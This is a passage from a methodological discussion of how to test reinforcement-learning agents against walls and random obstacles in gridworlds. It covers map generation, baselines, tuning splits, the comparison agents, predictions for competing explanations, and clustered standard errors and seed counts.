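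The simulator doesn't need to check for a path to the goal when the map changes at every step, because a sealed goal opens again a moment later. When the tester compares changing and lasting maps with the same fraction of cells closed, though, the simulator should draw both from the same set of accepted maps. Otherwise the two conditions would differ in which cells are closed as well as in how long they stay closed. The simulator can't draw the changing maps from that set when the tester matches the conditions by how much they harm the plain agent, because hardly any map with 54 per cent of its cells closed has a path.

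The path search also finds the shortest route on each map, which gives the best achievable return. The tester needs this return to calculate the agent's regret. For hidden walls, the tester also needs a second reference, the return of an agent that doesn't know the map. On the one-gap wall, an agent that knows the map gets a return of 0.878, while the searching agent described earlier averages 0.847. The difference of 0.031 comes from having to find the gap, and a tester who reported only the first reference would count it as a weakness of the agent.

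The drop in performance from the empty grid to the changed one is not enough by itself. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent performing at chance in both training and testing shows no drop. The drop can also be small because the test layouts happen to be easy. The survey recommends reporting the drop in addition to the test performance.

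### What the agent sees, remembers and may try

A test with walls the agent can't see measures how it copes with failed moves. If the agent can see the walls, the test also measures how its network responds to an unfamiliar sight. Kirk and colleagues' definitions specify whether the agent observes which environment it is in. Both versions are worth running, but their results need separate tables.

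The test should also control for memory. In Ashlag and colleagues' Pusher experiment, all the agents used a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next. Comparing one of these agents with an adversarially trained agent without memory would mix the effect of the training method with the effect of memory. The simplest remedy is to give every method the same network and run each with and without memory. Even an agent with memory may not have learned to use it, because nothing in the empty grid rewards remembering a failed move.

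Each method also has to get the same number of attempts. In the SMERL experiments, Kumar and colleagues ran the best of the five policies five more times to obtain its score. The extra runs matter because the highest of five noisy returns is partly luck. But choosing the policy still uses experience from the changed environment, which Kirk and colleagues exclude from their definition of zero-shot generalisation. A tester could run one comparison with a single attempt per method and another with five. In both, each method would decide how to use its attempts and then be scored on new episodes on the same map.

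The time limit alone can determine whether a test shows a difference between walls and noise. Suppose a fixed-route agent needs fourteen moves and six of the 62 cells are closed at random. With a limit of fourteen steps, it succeeds 27 per cent of the time if the map changes at every step and 23 per cent if the map stays fixed, so persistence seems to matter little. With a limit of twenty steps, the figures are 99.9 and 23 per cent. Reporting success for every time limit, as Ashlag and colleagues did, shows how the difference depends on the limit.

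### Tuning and comparison agents

Every method has settings, such as an entropy coefficient or an adversary's budget. If a tester chooses them by performance on the test maps, the final score is too high. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) similarly found that settings chosen on some random seeds (the numbers that determine the chance events in a training run) often did markedly worse on others. The paper recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on different ones, and calls it unfair to report results on the tuning seeds for a new method but on the test seeds for its competitors.

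This design needs three separate sets of maps, one for methods that train on layouts, one for choosing settings, and one for the final test. Every method should get the same number of tuning runs. Ashlag and colleagues' 5 per cent rule avoids tuning on obstacles, but it can leave some methods performing below their best, so the tester should also show results over a range of coefficients and budgets.

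Kirk and colleagues warn that relying entirely on a random generator for benchmark levels limits how precise the research can be, and recommend adding factors that the tester controls. In this test, those factors are the persistence, the correlation length, the direction of the walls and the fraction closed. The tester can train on some values and hold back others, for example by training on horizontal walls and testing on vertical ones.

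The comparison needs the following agents:

- A plain agent, trained only in the empty environment.
- Agents with policy entropy and agents with state entropy, each at several coefficients.
- Agents trained against an adversary that replaces actions and agents trained against one that applies forces, each at several budgets.
- An agent trained on maps from the test generator, and another trained on maps with different shapes.
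- A set of five deliberately different policies, and a set of five plain agents trained from different seeds.
- A random walker and a planner that knows the map.

The set of five plain agents shows how much of any gain comes from having five tries. The last two agents provide reference points for the other scores, which *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends. Another useful reference would be a searcher that knows how the generator works, because it would show how much an agent could gain by inferring the rest of a wall from one bump. Zhou and Ceyhan prove that, in their model, taking the correlation between obstacles into account never increases the expected cost compared with ignoring it.

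### What each explanation predicts

The four conditions are useful only if competing explanations predict different results in them. The table lists six claims, most of them from the arguments in earlier sections. The two conditions with changing maps share a column, on the assumption that the agent cannot see the cells around it.

| Claim | Map changes every step | Lasting map, cells unrelated | Lasting map, cells together | Result that would refute the claim |
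|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training protects against noise but not walls | Clear lead over the plain agent | Smaller lead | No lead | An equally large lead against walls |
| State entropy protects against correlated changes better than policy entropy | Little difference | Policy entropy level or slightly ahead | State entropy clearly ahead | Policy entropy does as well against walls at its best coefficient |
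| Only persistence matters | One ranking of the methods | A different ranking | The same ranking as with unrelated cells | The ranking changes with the correlation length |
| Agents need to remember failures | Memory makes no difference | Memory helps | Memory helps more | Memory helps no more against walls than against noise |
| Agents need several different solutions | No gain over five plain agents | Some gain | Larger gain | Five plain agents do as well against walls |
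| Agents need practice with similar layouts | Little gain | Best after practice with scattered blocks | Best after practice with walls | An agent trained only in the empty environment does as well |

The claims are compatible. For instance, state entropy may help by giving an agent several routes, and memory may then help the agent choose among them.

Walls may be hard for every agent, so a low score against them is not enough to support the claim about adversarial training. The tester has to compare the adversarially trained agent's lead over a plain agent under noise with its lead against walls. In the SMERL experiments, RARL beat an ordinary agent under forces but not with an obstacle, which fits the claim. But the obstacle differed from the forces in duration, location and strength, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

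The bare grid can't test this claim. The best response to random failures there is to keep going, which a plain agent already does, so robust methods have no advantage to lose. The test needs a task where robustness to noise improves performance, such as pushing a cylinder to a goal, or crossing a grid that has penalized cells beside the shortest route and moves that sometimes go sideways.

In Pusher, the generator could close areas of the tabletop instead of cells. A solid block that appears for one step may land on the cylinder, so the simulator could instead apply a strong resisting force to the cylinder wherever the field is high. It could either redraw the field at every step or keep it fixed, so that the two conditions differ only in the force's persistence. A final condition with solid blocks would show whether the results hold for a real wall.

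Agents trained on one kind of wall layout also need to be tested on another. If an agent trained on vertical walls does well on new vertical walls but fails on horizontal ones, it learned something specific to vertical walls. If it does well on both, the designer may need to foresee fewer kinds of layout than the earlier examples suggest.

### How many maps and how many agents

A large number of episodes can give a false impression of precision. If an agent succeeds in half of 200 independent episodes, the standard error of its success rate is $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or 3.5 percentage points. Now suppose the 200 episodes consist of 20 on each of ten maps. Episodes on one map tend to end the same way, because the wall either lies across the agent's usual route or doesn't. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes on the same map, and there are $n$ maps with $m$ episodes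 each, the standard error for a success rate $s$ becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the bracket is 10.5 and the standard error rises to about 11.5 points. The 200 episodes contain as much information as 19 independent ones.

| Maps | Episodes per map | Correlation within a map | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | Not relevant | 3.5 points |
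| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 11.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 11.2 points |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 15.8 points |

Running fifty times as many episodes on the same ten maps barely helps, so adding new maps is far more useful than repeating old ones. The last row applies to an agent that always acts the same way on a map with no other randomness, where every repeat is identical.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) addresses the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions often concern one passage of text. It recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation within each group. Using the ordinary formula here would be especially misleading because it would be wrong for only half of the design. The formula is correct when the map changes at every step, since the episodes are then independent, but when the maps last, it overstates the precision of the results that the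 claim about walls depends on.

Whether to cluster standard errors also depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision follows from how researchers drew the sample or designed the experiment. If ten maps are a sample from a generator that could produce millions, the adjustment is necessary. Ashlag and colleagues' wall can stand in only six columns, and 200 episodes cover each about 33 times. Their test leaves little doubt about how the agents perform with those six walls, but it can't show how they would perform with other shapes.

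A test should run both methods on the same maps, so that an unusually hard map lowers both scores. If each method's success rate has a standard error of 11.5 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 16.3 points when the methods run on different maps. If they run on the same maps and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 7.3 points. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends such paired comparisons, and suggests setting the environment's random seed separately from the agent's so that different agents can be tested under identical conditions.

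Training also adds chance variation, because two agents trained by the same method can learn different routes. Suppose their success rates against walls have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible if some learn the edge route and others the staircase. The standard error of the average is then 8.9 points with 5 trained agents, 4 with 25, and 2 with 100. The claim about adversarial training depends on four such averages, one for each of two methods under each of two conditions. If these averages were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two leads would be twice as large, or 8 points with 25 agents per method. Even a real difference of 10 points would then be hard to distinguish from chance. Testing the same trained agents in every condition helps, because an agent's general skill affects both of its scores.

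*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, supports using more agents than is usual. It found that bootstrapped confidence intervals, which researchers compute by repeatedly resampling their results, often miss the true value when there are few seeds. It concludes that trustworthy intervals require at least 100 seeds per method and environment. That number comes from a comparison of many algorithms, so a narrower test with a large effect may need fewer.

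Using 100 seeds is practical on a small grid. Ashlag and colleagues report that training 25 agents of each of three kinds for MiniGrid takes about twelve hours on one graphics card. At that rate, training 100 agents of each of eight kinds would take about 128 hours, or a little over five days. The actual time would be longer, because tuning adds runs and adversarial methods train a second learner.
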